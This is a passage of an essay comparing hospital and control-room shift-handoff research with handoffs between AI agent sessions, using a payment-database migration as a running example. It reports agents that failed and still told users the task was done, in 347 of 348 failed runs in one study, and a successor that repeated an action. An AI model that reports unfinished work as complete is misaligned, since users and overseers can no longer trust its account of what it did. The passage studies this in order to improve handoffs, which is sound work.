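Chao and colleagues also examined the internals of LightMem, which stores memories for a model and retrieves them later. When the question contained the false assumption, LightMem retrieved the newer statement in 77.5% of cases, and the model still failed in 99% of those. The old entry was usually still in the store, with nothing to mark it as out of date. Whenever new information arrives, their own prototype checks which old entries no longer hold. It raised the same underlying model's score from 8.7% to 68%, but it handled only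 32% to 43% of the ordinary requests correctly, and its designers also wrote the benchmark.

Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a change to a tool makes an agent's earlier experience out of date. An agent first scheduled a calendar event, entering the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests" without announcing the change. It still accepted requests that used "attendees" but ignored that field. When the agent had to schedule a second event, it received a tool description that listed "guests" but wrote "attendees" again. The service stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

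Across six models, agents with no earlier task succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases when the documentation was complete. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 26% to 49%, with the 49% coming from cases where the tool description in front of them included the new field or value. At most 6% of the experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent reported the task as done.

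In this main experiment, the outdated information was the agent's own earlier work, still in its context window. Xu and colleagues found the same failure when they put the experience in memory files or retrieved notes, which are closer to a handoff. They also cite an experiment by Nakayashiki, who gave agents inherited memories containing a rule that had since changed. When allowed two checks in six actions, the agents rarely looked at the original record. When allowed four, they looked in 88.7% of cases. Some of the misplaced trust may therefore come from agents trying to save actions, and it may shrink when they have more room to check.

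The models Xu and colleagues used were mostly small or fast, but larger models have similar habits. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes some of an agent's commands partway through a task and counts how often the agent keeps using the old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did so an average of 2.33 times per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Persistent memory usually reduced the count, roughly halving Gemini's, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76. Notes can help an agent keep up with changes, but they can also keep it using old commands if it doesn't revise them.

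Successors can also trust a correct note too little. In the harder tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system supplied the correct, current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In one job in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), the record showed that the predecessor had already updated the address on an order, and only the final report remained. One successor, running a Qwen model, updated the address again and never sent the report. Such repetition occurred in only 2 of 114 continuations, but repeating a payment would charge someone twice.

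### Rewriting a line about the payment database

Suppose an agent is moving five tables of a payment database to a new one, and its handoff note begins "Two tables done". The agent knows what it did to the tables, so the note seems clear to it. Its successor could take "done" to mean copied, copied and checked, or already in use by the company's application. If the tables were only copied, customers' payments are still going into the old ones. A successor that assumes more was done will copy the other three tables and switch the application over, and every payment since the first copy will be missing from the new database. If it then writes its own note on the same assumption, the next session will start with the same mistaken belief.

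A version that leaves less to the reader might be:

> I copied the customer and payment tables to the new database at 14:10, and the row counts matched then. The application still writes to the old tables. Before switching it to the new database, copy the rows added since 14:10 and compare the counts again.

The second sentence gives the current state, which Yaremko left out of his entry. The successor can see how old the check is from the time next to the row counts, regardless of the note's date. The last sentence states a piece of knowledge as a task, the kind of item that was communicated successfully more often in Chicago.

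The next part of the original, "one test fails, cause unknown", has the same weakness. KC and Budathoki print a sample note with the exact command for the failing test and the test's output, and they list what remains uncertain under a separate heading. If the predecessor suspects a rounding error, it should record this as a guess and add what it has tried so far, or the successor may spend its session on rounding. Even a careful line can be misread. On a ward, a read-back, in which the incoming person repeats the message in their own words, would often expose the mistake, but the successor usually has nobody to repeat it to.

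## Fixed formats: SBAR, I-PASS and structured agent notes

A successor can't question a predecessor that has stopped, but a fixed format can prescribe fields for the questions every handoff note has to answer. Hospitals have invented many such formats. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review from AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research, identified twelve. The reviewers looked for studies of shift handoffs since 2013 that had measured patient outcomes, and found evidence from more than one site for only two of the twelve formats, SBAR and I-PASS.

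### SBAR

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse using it to phone a doctor might start with the situation (Mrs Hall has become short of breath) and add the background (she had a hip operation two days ago). She would then give her assessment (it could be a blood clot in the lung) and end with a recommendation (please come and examine her now). The doctor learns at once why she is calling, and the call ends with what she wants him to do.

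SBAR is the format staff are most likely to have learned. *Exploring Communication Tools in Clinical Settings* (Chan, Poon and colleagues, 2026) found SBAR or a variant in 12 of 17 studies of handoff training, and I-PASS, which only doctors used, in three.

An SBAR report on the payment database might read: "The move has stopped with two of five tables copied and one test failing. The test compares totals in the old and new databases. Rounding may be the cause. Find out before copying anything else." This would work well for a phone call about the test, but a whole night's work usually leaves several things to do and several that may go wrong, and SBAR has no separate field for either.

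SBAR was designed to improve handovers, and the evidence that it also makes patients safer is mixed. Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018) reviewed that evidence in *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*. According to AHRQ's summary of the review, five studies found significantly better patient outcomes, about a third found no benefit, and the quality of the evidence was low. The outcomes ranged from falls to deaths, and some of the hospitals had introduced SBAR for communication in general, so the review provides only limited evidence about shift changes.

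A later review by Lo and colleagues (2021) covered 28 controlled studies in which staff learned SBAR. Ten reported clinical outcomes, but none of those ten also checked whether staff followed the format or communicated more clearly. If patients did no better in one of these studies, readers cannot tell whether SBAR failed or staff stopped using it.

### I-PASS field by field

Pediatricians in Boston developed I-PASS. According to Harvard Medical School, Christopher Landrigan and Amy Starmer noticed that residents, doctors still learning a specialty, were taught set formats for taking a patient's history and presenting a case on daily rounds, but mostly improvised at shift changes. The five letters stand for the fields in the table, and the last column fills them in for the payment database.

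| Field | On a ward | In the payment case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Serious: the application still writes customers' payments to the old tables |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan | Five tables to move. Customer and payment tables copied at 14:10; row counts matched then. One test fails, cause unknown; rounding suspected, not confirmed |
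| Action list | What the incoming doctor has to do | Find out why the test fails. Copy the other three tables. Before switching the application over, copy the rows added since 14:10 and compare the counts again |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What may go wrong, and what to do then | If the counts differ after a copy, leave the application on the old tables and tell a person |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points | The successor can restate the job, but the predecessor is no longer there to correct it |

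The last field is a short conversation, so it can't go into a note. The other four can, and two of them need an entry even when there is nothing to report. In the largest early study of I-PASS, the researchers accepted "nothing to do" as an action list and a statement that nobody expected trouble as a contingency plan. These entries show the incoming doctor that a colleague had nothing to report and didn't just forget, whereas an omission in free text could mean either.

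I-PASS has no field for the company's order about deletion. A writer might put it in the contingency plans, but those are for things that may happen, and the order applies whatever happens. Hospitals have standing orders too, such as a patient's wish not to be resuscitated, and neither SBAR nor I-PASS has a letter for them. HANDOFFS has a D for "do not resuscitate" and an A for allergies. The hospitals that first tested I-PASS on a large scale dealt with this in the written version, where the researchers also looked for an allergy list, the code status, a medication list, and dated laboratory results and vital signs. So the note on the payment database needs one more line, such as "Do not delete the old tables until a person approves."

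### Whether patients do better

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they counted medical errors for six months, introduced the format over the next six, then counted for six more, at the same time of year as the first count. The study covered 10,740 admissions. Errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed the patient, fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

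The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, and no hospital kept its old practice over the same months for comparison, so other changes during that time could explain part of the drop. They still give fairly good reasons to credit the programme. Harm that better care could not have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 per 100 admissions before the programme and 2.8 after, so the patients had probably not become healthier. Two doctors judged each suspected error without knowing which period it came from. But the nurses who searched the records for errors did know, and the doctors agreed on how to classify an incident only 70% of the time before discussing it.

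Fuller notes did not always come with fewer errors. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but the error rate fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three it rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though this could be chance. Results also varied by type of error. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, but medication errors, almost half of the total before the programme, hardly changed (12.0 before and 11.1 after), even though more of the written handoffs included a medication list. Many of these medication errors probably had nothing to do with shift changes. Still, a hospital can't tell whether its patients are safer by checking only that its forms are complete.

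The same team later took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and adult wards, with much less money and administrative help. Harvard Medical School reports that complete written handoffs rose from 10% to 74% and complete spoken ones from 20% to 66%, while adverse events fell by 47%. The effect was bigger than in the first study despite the reduced support, which is a little surprising. Physicians at the hospitals collected data before, during and after the change, so they knew which period they were recording. Landrigan and Starmer also hold equity in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS. Independent trials are more valuable for these reasons, though none of them shows that the result is wrong.

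In *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, Parent, LaGrone and colleagues (2018) report a stepped-wedge trial of a local version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units. Units switched to the new format at different times in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The trial covered 1,488 handoffs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Standardized handoff improves ICU provider preparedness, reduces early morning order entry*. With the format, the odds that clinicians felt unprepared because of a poor handoff were about a fifth of what they were without it. MDedge's *Short Takes* gives the odds ratio as 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, which corresponds to a reduction in the odds of between 26% and 97%.

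Clinicians may feel better prepared without treating patients better, and the trial offers no evidence that patients benefited. Accounts of it conflict on whether it measured patient outcomes. PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* reports no association between the curriculum and length of stay, time on a ventilator or the need to put a breathing tube back in. UW Medicine, the researchers' own institution, said the study did not measure outcomes such as length of stay or mortality.

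Other controlled trials also mostly measured effects on staff and paperwork. In a large training programme for hospital doctors, Payne and colleagues (2012) compared a standard web-based form with the usual methods. The form improved documentation of key information, and residents thought patients were safer, according to PSNet's *Avoiding handover fumbles* (2013). In *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) randomised groups of staff or patients on a general medical ward. With the structured handoff, the outgoing team told the night doctor about more patients, 62.9 per 1,000 person-nights compared with 46.9. The only other process measure that differed was resource use, which was higher in the structured group, at 26.4 units per 1,000 person-days compared with 17.6. Doctors who hear about more patients may order more for them, which could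 be better care or waste.

AHRQ reviewed 13 studies, four of them randomised, and concluded with moderate certainty that I-PASS improves patient outcomes. For SBAR the certainty was low. Most of the evidence comes from doctors handing over to other doctors in teaching hospitals, so it is weaker support for using these formats with nurses or in small hospitals, and weaker still for software agents.

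### Which part of the programme does the work

The hospitals in these studies introduced much more than a form. The nine-hospital programme had seven elements, including the mnemonic. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors received their own training, then watched residents hand over and gave them feedback. The programme also included a campaign with a logo and posters. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine which elements mattered most.

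Studies elsewhere rarely test the mnemonic by itself either. *Daily handover in surgery* (Ryan, McHugh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 41 studies, 38 of which compared one period with a later one. Seven used a mnemonic such as SBAR or I-PASS, always with other changes. Eleven introduced only a document, so there is more evidence about a form by itself than about an acronym by itself.

An audit at a hospital in Wales comes closest to showing the effect of a single field. In *Standardised proformas improve patient handover*, Ferran, Metcalfe and O'Doherty (2008) collected the sheets that doctors on an orthopaedic unit used at shift changes. The doctors wrote on plain paper for one week and used a printed form in a later week.

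| Item | Plain paper | Printed form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks done or outstanding | 31% | 100% |
| Side of the injury | 57% | 98% |
| Relevant blood results | 19% | 21% |
| All items together | 73% | 93% |

The form had no field for blood results, and Ferran and colleagues suspect that this is why doctors didn't record them more often than before. If the doctors had merely become more careful because the form was new, they would presumably have written down more blood results too. They also didn't know that anyone was studying their handoffs, since the researchers had told them that the sheets were for testing a database. The audit was small, with 48 patients in one week and 55 in the other, and it measured only what was on the sheets, though this included details that matter to a surgeon, such as the side of the injury.

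Nasiri, Lotfi and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, observed operating-room staff in Iran who changed shifts during surgery. Before training, the scrub staff, who pass instruments to the surgeon, left out about 18% of the items on a standard list. After training but without the checklist, they left out 15%, a difference that could be chance. With the checklist on the wall, they left out 12%, significantly less than either. The staff were often interrupted, and the researchers think the checklist helped them resume where they had stopped. The study was not randomised and covered 120 handovers among 40 people, so it is only modest evidence that the checklist adds something to training.

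However, *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)*, a study of a Brazilian children's ward, suggests that discussions of teamwork and errors may have helped as well as the mnemonic. Interruptions and unrelated conversation took up less time after I-PASS was introduced, and no field on a form would directly cause that.

The choice of fields may matter too. The review *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation* describes a simulation in which staff using Flex 11, a set of cards in 11 categories, passed on more information in the same time than staff using SBAR. The extra prompts may just have drawn out more facts, which is not always an improvement, since the doctors in the Geneva simulation already said a good deal that wasn't essential.

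Giving an item its own field on the form seems to get it into the note. That protects the patient only if leaving the item out was causing harm, and the studies that found less harm had changed much more than the form.

### "Handoff Debt": four views of an unfinished repair

Software agents allow a cleaner experiment because a researcher can freeze a half-finished job and give identical copies to several successors. KC and Budathoki did this with 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source programs, with tests that show whether a repair works. The tasks have difficulty ratings between 15 minutes and four hours.

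The predecessor was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The experimenters stopped it when it had first changed the code, when it had first seen a test result, and, in the 31 tasks where this happened, when it had first changed the code again after a failed test. This gave 181 stopping points. From each one, three successors continued separately: Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Every successor received the original description of the task and the files as the predecessor had left them. It also received one of four views of the earlier work:

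- nothing more (files only);
- the raw record of everything the predecessor had done and seen up to that point;
- a summary in free text;
- a structured note with fixed fields.

A program filled some fields of the structured note directly from the logs, including the changed files, the last test command and its result. The predecessor's model wrote the rest, which covered its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the evidence, the failures, what remained uncertain, what might need undoing, and the recommended next action. All successors had instructions to treat the notes as history and to check important claims against the files. The main study used four views and three successors, for a total of 2,172 runs.

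The table shows the share of runs that ended in a working repair and the median number of events (actions and their results) the successor needed.

| Successor | Files only | Raw record | Free summary | Structured note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
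| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Any account of the earlier work reduced the successor's effort, but probably by less than the table suggests. Going by the medians, structured notes cut Qwen's events by 44%. When KC and Budathoki paired each run with the files-only run from the same stopping point, the 95% interval for the reduction was 24% to 34%. For Gemma it was 1% to 18%, and for Devstral 17% to 28%. The paired figures are a better guide to what a note saves on a given job. The counts also leave out the effort of writing the notes.

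The successors' solve rates improved less reliably. The raw record raised them by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points across the three models, and none of these gains looks like chance. Structured notes raised Devstral's rate by 10.5 points (interval 5.0 to 16.0). The measured gains were smaller for Qwen, at 4.4 points (−0.6 to 9.4), and Gemma, at 1.1 points (−3.3 to 5.5), so the notes may not have helped either model.

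Part of the improvement came from successors leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 stopping points, the predecessor had already solved the problem. Devstral kept the solution working in 77% of these cases when it had only the files and in 93% when it also had a structured note. This difference accounts for about ten of its 19 extra successes with structured notes overall. On the 110 jobs that still needed finishing, the notes raised Devstral's solve rate from 13.6% to 20.9% and Qwen's from 23.6% to 26.4%, while Gemma's fell from 17.3% to 16.4%.

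Successors that had only the files needed the most events and solved the fewest tasks when they took over just after a failed test and a first change in response. On those tasks, Devstral solved 19.4% from the files alone, 35.5% with a structured note, and 38.7% with either the free summary or the raw record. Qwen went from 35.5% with the files alone to 45.2% with either the structured note or the free summary. Gemma solved 38.7% from the files alone, did no better with the structured note, and fell to 32.3% with the free summary. These numbers are rough because there were only 31 such stopping points, so one more success moves a figure by about three percentage points.

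### Structured notes against free summaries

The fixed fields made almost no difference. For all three successors, solve rates with the structured note and the free summary were within 1.2 percentage points of each other, and successors given the free summary needed slightly fewer events. The intervals for the savings overlap almost completely for Devstral and partly for Qwen and Gemma.

This may be partly because the free summary was also guided. The template that KC and Budathoki print for it lists the investigation, the edits, the attempts at testing, the uncertainty and the next steps, which covers most of the information required in the fields. A summary without this guidance might have done worse. In *The Agent Board*, a plain checklist of facts was enough to transfer every item.

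The structured note did better in some individual cases and worse in others. In one repair to Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, only the successor with the structured note succeeded. The note named the bug and the relevant test, and recorded that the predecessor was unsure about its partial fix. In a repair to pytest, a tool for running tests, the structured note left it unclear whether the code had passed, and its reader failed, while the readers of the free summary and the raw record succeeded. In another Sphinx repair, only the successor with the raw record succeeded.

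KC and Budathoki reviewed the failures by hand and found that a compact note sometimes left out the exact test command or a warning needed for the next edit. Some successors trusted the predecessor's interpretation and continued in a direction that didn't work. The raw record could be so noisy that its reader had to work to separate dead ends from useful evidence.

The main result holds up well within its setting. When the researchers repeated 40 of the stopping points three times with Qwen, successors with some account of the earlier work again needed 43% to 59% fewer events than those without one. The researchers also used Gemma and Devstral as predecessors, for 6,120 runs in all, and in each of the nine pairings successors needed less effort with the raw record than with the files alone.

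The setting is narrow, though. All the models were fairly small, with 24 to 31 billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now available. They all used the same program for running agents. The tests measure whether a repair works but not whether the code is easy to maintain. Most importantly, each job changed hands only once, so errors could not build up from note to note. In at least one experiment with a longer chain of handoffs, a request for a structured ledger failed.

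The experiment also gave every successor the original task description word for word, so successors had the user's orders even if the note left them out. The experiments on compaction found the loss of such orders more often than any other. The structured note had no field for standing restrictions because it didn't need one here. A format that did well in this experiment could still drop the order about the old tables when the successor has only the note.

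### What fields are good for

For people, fixed formats most clearly improve the parts of a handoff they tend to skip. A doctor who always explains why a child is in hospital may still forget to say what to do if the fever comes back. The doctors in Geneva spent nearly three quarters of their words on the patient summary and often gave no warning at all. I-PASS significantly improved the severity ratings and contingency plans in written handoffs at all nine hospitals, but the patient summary at only six and the to-do list at only five.

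Some separate evidence supports the idea behind the severity field. Ryan and colleagues found three studies in which surgical teams introduced a way of marking high-risk patients, such as a traffic-light system. All three reported improvements, but each team had changed other things at the same time.

Language models don't seem to need much help recording what happened during the work, since their free-form summaries covered it about as well as the structured notes did. They do lose the user's standing instructions, so a format for agents should probably start with those, and the fields in "Handoff Debt" would be a reasonable second part. This fits the earlier experiments in which a separate list kept nearly all the standing instructions and a simple "stop" label prevented the forbidden actions.

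Agent notes also have an advantage over most hospital forms, because a program can copy a test command or an order from the log word for word. Only eight of the 24 electronic tools in Ryan and colleagues' review filled in anything automatically, so doctors typed most of the rest and could mistype it or leave it out. In the payment case, the harness could copy the company's sentence about the old tables into every note, and the model would write only the parts that need judgement, such as its suspicion about rounding.

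But long forms have drawbacks. The doctors in Wales complied with the first version of their form only 78% of the time. Ferran and colleagues then asked them what they needed and added, among other things, a space for the patient's ward, which helped the doctors plan their rounds. Everybody used the second version. The researchers still wanted a field for blood results, but they hesitated to add much more in case the form became too cumbersome. An agent won't refuse to fill in a field, but every field takes up room in the successor's context window, and a field that rarely matters can make an important one easier to miss.

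## Questions, read-back and overlap between shifts

I-PASS ends with a conversation, which some researchers consider the core of the handoff, with the form only an aid to it. Cohen, Hilligoss and Amaral (2012), in *A handoff is not a telegram*, argue that many efforts to improve hospital handoffs wrongly assume that one person simply sends information and another receives it. In their view, the two people work out an understanding of the patient together, and the handoff succeeds if the incoming person can then make sense of what happens next.

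### What the conversation is for

Their example is a 63-year-old man recovering from septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. His pressure dropped a little overnight. The outgoing doctor thinks the staff may have removed too much fluid from his blood, but she isn't sure whether the infection is coming back. She could tell her colleague all of that, or say only that he was "just a bit dry overnight". Both versions report the same problem, but a colleague who heard only the second would be slower to suspect infection if the pressure fell again. She could enter either version on a form with a space for blood pressure.

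Much of the support for this view comes from research on language and teamwork outside medicine. The medical evidence that Cohen and colleagues cite is indirect. In one study, doctors agreed on the patient's main problem in fewer than half of handoffs from an emergency department to a ward. In another, incoming residents usually asked no questions, and important information was missing or garbled in more than 20% of handoffs.

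A handoff conversation can also serve several purposes at once. *Patient handoffs* (Patterson and Wears, 2010) reviewed about 400 articles and identified seven purposes. Most of the literature treated a handoff as information processing. Other articles treated it as a story that should stress how the patient differs from the usual one (an allergy to the standard antibiotic, for example), as a chance to notice wrong assumptions, or as a transfer of responsibility. The other three purposes were social exchange, adjustment across a network of specialists, and maintaining a group's norms.

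These purposes can compete. A complete report serves information processing, but it may make a patient's allergy easy to miss. In an interview for *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs* (2010), Wears similarly said that irrelevant details drown out the important ones. His team had begun by looking for weak points in emergency department shift changes, but soon found cases in which the handoff had allowed staff to recover from a problem before it became a disaster.

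A simpler explanation for most bad handoffs is that somebody left something out. The interns in Arora's study complained more often of missing information than of missing conversations, and the doctors in Wales recorded their tasks once they had a printed form. Cohen and colleagues accept that some facts must be passed on, such as a drug dose or an order not to resuscitate. If most losses are of this kind, a better document is the easier remedy, and it also works at night when nobody is around to ask.

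Neither side of the argument can explain all the evidence. The interns in Chicago had both a conversation and a written handoff, yet they often failed to get the most important item across. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2012 that there was little evidence that mnemonics improve care, but that claim is out of date because the large I-PASS study came later. I-PASS combines fields with a conversation, though, so its success doesn't settle the argument. A document seems the right way to pass on a patient's code status, and a conversation the right way to pass on a doctor's doubts about a diagnosis.

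### Four control rooms

Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, drew up a list of 21 strategies and searched for them in observers' existing field notes from four settings where a mistake can kill: NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. In all four, the outgoing and incoming person spoke face to face, and the incoming person could ask questions.

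| Setting | Usual length of the talk | What the incoming person looks at | After the talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle mission control | 10 minutes | Recent log entries, flight plan, displays, audio channels | Both work side by side for an hour |
| Nuclear plants | 10–15 minutes | Recent log entries, control panels and alarms | Outgoing person stays only if something is unusual |
| Railway dispatch | 5–10 minutes | Recent log entries, wall and desk displays, audio channels | Outgoing person stays only if something is unusual |
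| Ambulance dispatch | 1–5 minutes | Map of vehicle positions, audio channels; log entries afterwards | Outgoing person stays only if something is unusual |

The hour of overlap at mission control lets the outgoing controller see what his colleague does with the information and correct misunderstandings that neither noticed while talking. Controllers there also overheard each other's updates. After taking over, the controller responsible for the shuttle's mechanical systems briefed the flight director, and the outgoing shift could hear and correct him.

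The outgoing controllers also explained where their team stood on decisions that might come up again. One team thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during re-entry. Because the incoming controller knew this, he could defend the recommendation if somebody reopened the question.

In every setting it was clear who was in charge, usually because the incoming person took over the seat or the headset. An ambulance dispatcher said that plugging in headphones too early was "almost insulting". People also finished short critical jobs before handing over. Once, at mission control, the outgoing person kept responsibility for several hours because nobody had diagnosed a fault in a power unit.

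The observers never saw two of the 21 strategies, reading the information back and giving it in the same order every time, although hospital reformers have promoted both. This is no reason for hospitals to drop them, because Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any strategy worked, and the observers had been studying other things. Control rooms also have a display that shows the state of the whole system at a glance, which wards lack. Ambulance dispatchers normally don't mention where the vehicles are, because the map shows it. They talk about what the map gets wrong or leaves out, such as a broken stretcher. A note on the payment database could likewise concentrate on what the database doesn't show.

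The same kinds of handover strategy turn up across industries. Clark, Stanton and Revell (2019), in *Identified handover tools and techniques in high-risk domains*, counted nineteen. According to Doyle (2019), in *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries*, they reviewed 83 papers, two thirds of which discussed standard protocols such as checklists and mnemonics. That share reflects what researchers have studied, and checklists are easier to study than conversations. Clark and colleagues treat two-way conversation as critical, and warn that relying too heavily on protocols can make a handover one-way and leave out context. They also published the review as a book chapter for designers of automated cars, whose drivers may have to take over from the machine.

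### What incoming staff say on a ward

Incoming staff vary a good deal in how much they contribute to a handover. Randell, Wilson and Woodward (2011), in *The importance of the verbal shift handover report*, observed 15 handovers between doctors and 33 between nurses on three English wards. On a general medical ward, the incoming nurses asked for details during the report and sometimes contradicted it. In an emergency assessment unit, they asked short questions, mostly for confirmation. On a children's surgical ward, the nurses said little, while the incoming doctors sometimes supplied facts about patients they already knew from earlier shifts.

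More experienced doctors may talk differently. In *Handover patterns* (2012), Ilan, LeBaron and colleagues analysed 40 filmed patient handovers by ten specialists who were finishing a week on duty in an Ontario intensive care unit. Each handover took about three minutes. The incoming doctor asked 3.9 questions on average, and asked none in only two handovers. Even so, questions made up 5.8% of the words.

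None of the doctors followed the order of SBAR. They opened with background 77.5% of the time and with the situation only 13.8%, then moved back and forth between history, results and interpretation. A recommendation was missing from 55% of the handovers, though this figure depends on the definition. When the coders used a different scheme with a field called "plan", the plan was missing from only 7.5%.

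Ilan and colleagues cautiously suggest that the apparent disorder is a sign of skill. A story about how the patient got into this state may be easier to remember and use than a list. They also consider that the doctors may simply have left recommendations out, or avoided giving advice to an equal. They did not measure how good the handovers were. The sample was small, and two of the ten doctors were also investigators, although the results were similar without them.

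### Read-back, step by step

Suppose that the night lead operator at Texas City had stayed to meet the day operator. A read-back might have gone like this:

1. The night operator says that he has brought raffinate into the unit and packed it.
2. The day operator puts this in his own words: the tower has liquid in it, and the exchangers and pipes are still empty.
3. The night operator compares this with what he meant and notices the difference.
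4. He corrects it: the exchangers and pipes are full too.
5. The day operator repeats the corrected version, and the night operator confirms it.

The second step matters most. If the day operator had only repeated the word "packed", the two would have agreed and the misunderstanding would have gone unnoticed. Repeating the exact words catches a misheard number or name, but to catch a wrong interpretation, the receiver has to say what the words mean for the job.

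Read-back can't recover what the sender never mentioned. If the outgoing nurse leaves out an allergy, the incoming nurse can repeat the report correctly and still not know about it. Read-back also doesn't catch a mistake that the sender believes. On the general medical ward in Randell's study, an outgoing nurse said that a patient was due for another echo, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but the doctors had decided against it. If the incoming nurse had read this back, the outgoing nurse would have confirmed it.

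It is hard to say how often staff read anything back. Patterson and colleagues never saw it in handoffs in their four settings. Doyle mentions it only in a closing list of other techniques. Ilan and colleagues counted questions but did not separate those that checked understanding from the rest, so their study gives no rate for intensive care.

### How a question uncovers a mistake

The incoming nurse did not accept the outgoing nurse's report about the scan because she had read the medical notes before the handover and knew that the doctors had cancelled the scan. The outgoing nurse insisted, so they checked the patient's record and found the doctor's entry. The conversation exposed the error only because the incoming nurse already had information from another source.

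Cohen and colleagues describe how an incoming doctor's question can expose an error even when he has no specific fact that contradicts the report. As he listens, he forms a picture of the patient and expects certain things to follow from it. If he hears oxygen levels at which staff would normally have put the patient on a ventilator, but nobody mentions one, something doesn't fit. He may only ask, "What was that sat [oxygen saturation] level?" To answer, the outgoing doctor has to look at the number again and may notice that she gave the wrong one or left out part of the story.

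Other questions challenge the decision itself. Wears gives the example of an incoming doctor who asks why nobody considered a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Nobody may have thought of it, or the team may have ruled it out, in which case the answer gives the newcomer a reason that was missing from the report.

Patterson and colleagues counted 75 questions in 16 handoffs at mission control. Only eight aimed to detect errors, for instance "Do you know that for sure?" The others started a topic, asked for more detail or checked understanding. Patterson and colleagues don't report how many of the eight uncovered a mistake.

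The outgoing person can also notice a mistake while giving the handover. In another of Randell's cases, a doctor heard overnight that a child had come in and that the mother was upset, but she didn't hear the child's name. On the ward, she asked about the patient with the upset mother, and a nurse told her that both were asleep and fine. While reporting this in the morning, the doctor realised that the nurse had probably meant a different child. At a bedside handover, a nurse said that a patient was waiting for a 24-hour recording device, and the patient corrected her, saying he already had it on.

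Questions help less when the incoming person knows too little to be surprised. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that incoming staff prepare for the handoff, as some doctors do by reading the electronic record first. The outgoing person also has to take the questions seriously. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, nurses who receive patients after surgery said the reports were full of irrelevant details, while those giving the reports did not always value the topics their colleagues asked about.

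### When the predecessor has gone

Some nurses have worked with a handoff much like an agent's, in which the incoming shift can't ask the outgoing one questions. Patterson and colleagues describe wards where the outgoing nurse records a report on tape and the next shift listens to it together. Everyone hears about every patient, which helps if a patient collapses and the nearest nurse needs to know whether to resuscitate. To allow questions, Patterson and colleagues suggest adding a brief meeting at the end. The outgoing nurse would hand the incoming nurse a physical token, such as a pager or a card for the patient, so that they have to meet in person.

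The closest equivalent for agents is to keep the old session available. If the harness has saved everything in the predecessor's context window, it can reload that text with the successor's question at the end, and the model will answer with that history in its context. This is better than a shift change in one way, because a successor could ask its question hours later, when it first needs the answer. In the control rooms, the outgoing person was usually out of reach after the update. For much the same reason, Wears praised a hospital policy that requires the outgoing person to call back after an hour.

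The old session could also do what the outgoing controller does during the hour of overlap. Suppose the successor on the payment database writes, "All five tables are copied, so I will delete the old ones." A predecessor that still has the company's order in its context could object before the successor deletes them. In Wang and colleagues' email test, the agent never broke its order as long as it had the full history.

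Each question to the predecessor costs money, because the model has to process the whole history again. On the longest jobs, where questions would help most, the predecessor may have gone through compaction itself and have only a summary to answer from. Its answer to "why did you do that?" may also be a guess, because the model will produce a plausible reason whether or not the record contains the real one. On short jobs, a successor that can read the raw record may gain little from asking.

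No published experiment seems to have compared successors that could question their predecessor with successors that could not. KC and Budathoki gave each successor a fixed view of the earlier work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* keeps the earlier history and the stopping point the same to compare one successor model with another. Both designs allow a fair comparison, but testing a predecessor that can answer questions would need a separate condition.

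A second substitute is to have the successor restate the task before it acts. It might write down the goal, the current state, the next step and what it must not do, and the harness could block commands that change the database until somebody approves the restatement. This gives the handoff something like the acceptance that the Joint Commission's definition requires. It is hard to find an approver who knows what the predecessor meant. A program can compare table names and test commands with the log. For the rest, a person could read the four-line restatement before a risky step, or another model could compare it with the user's original messages.

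Restating an order may also help the agent follow it. Repeating the email order after compaction helped in Wang and colleagues' test, but the researchers supplied the order. A successor that restates an incomplete note will leave out the same things, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of a successor's own restatement.

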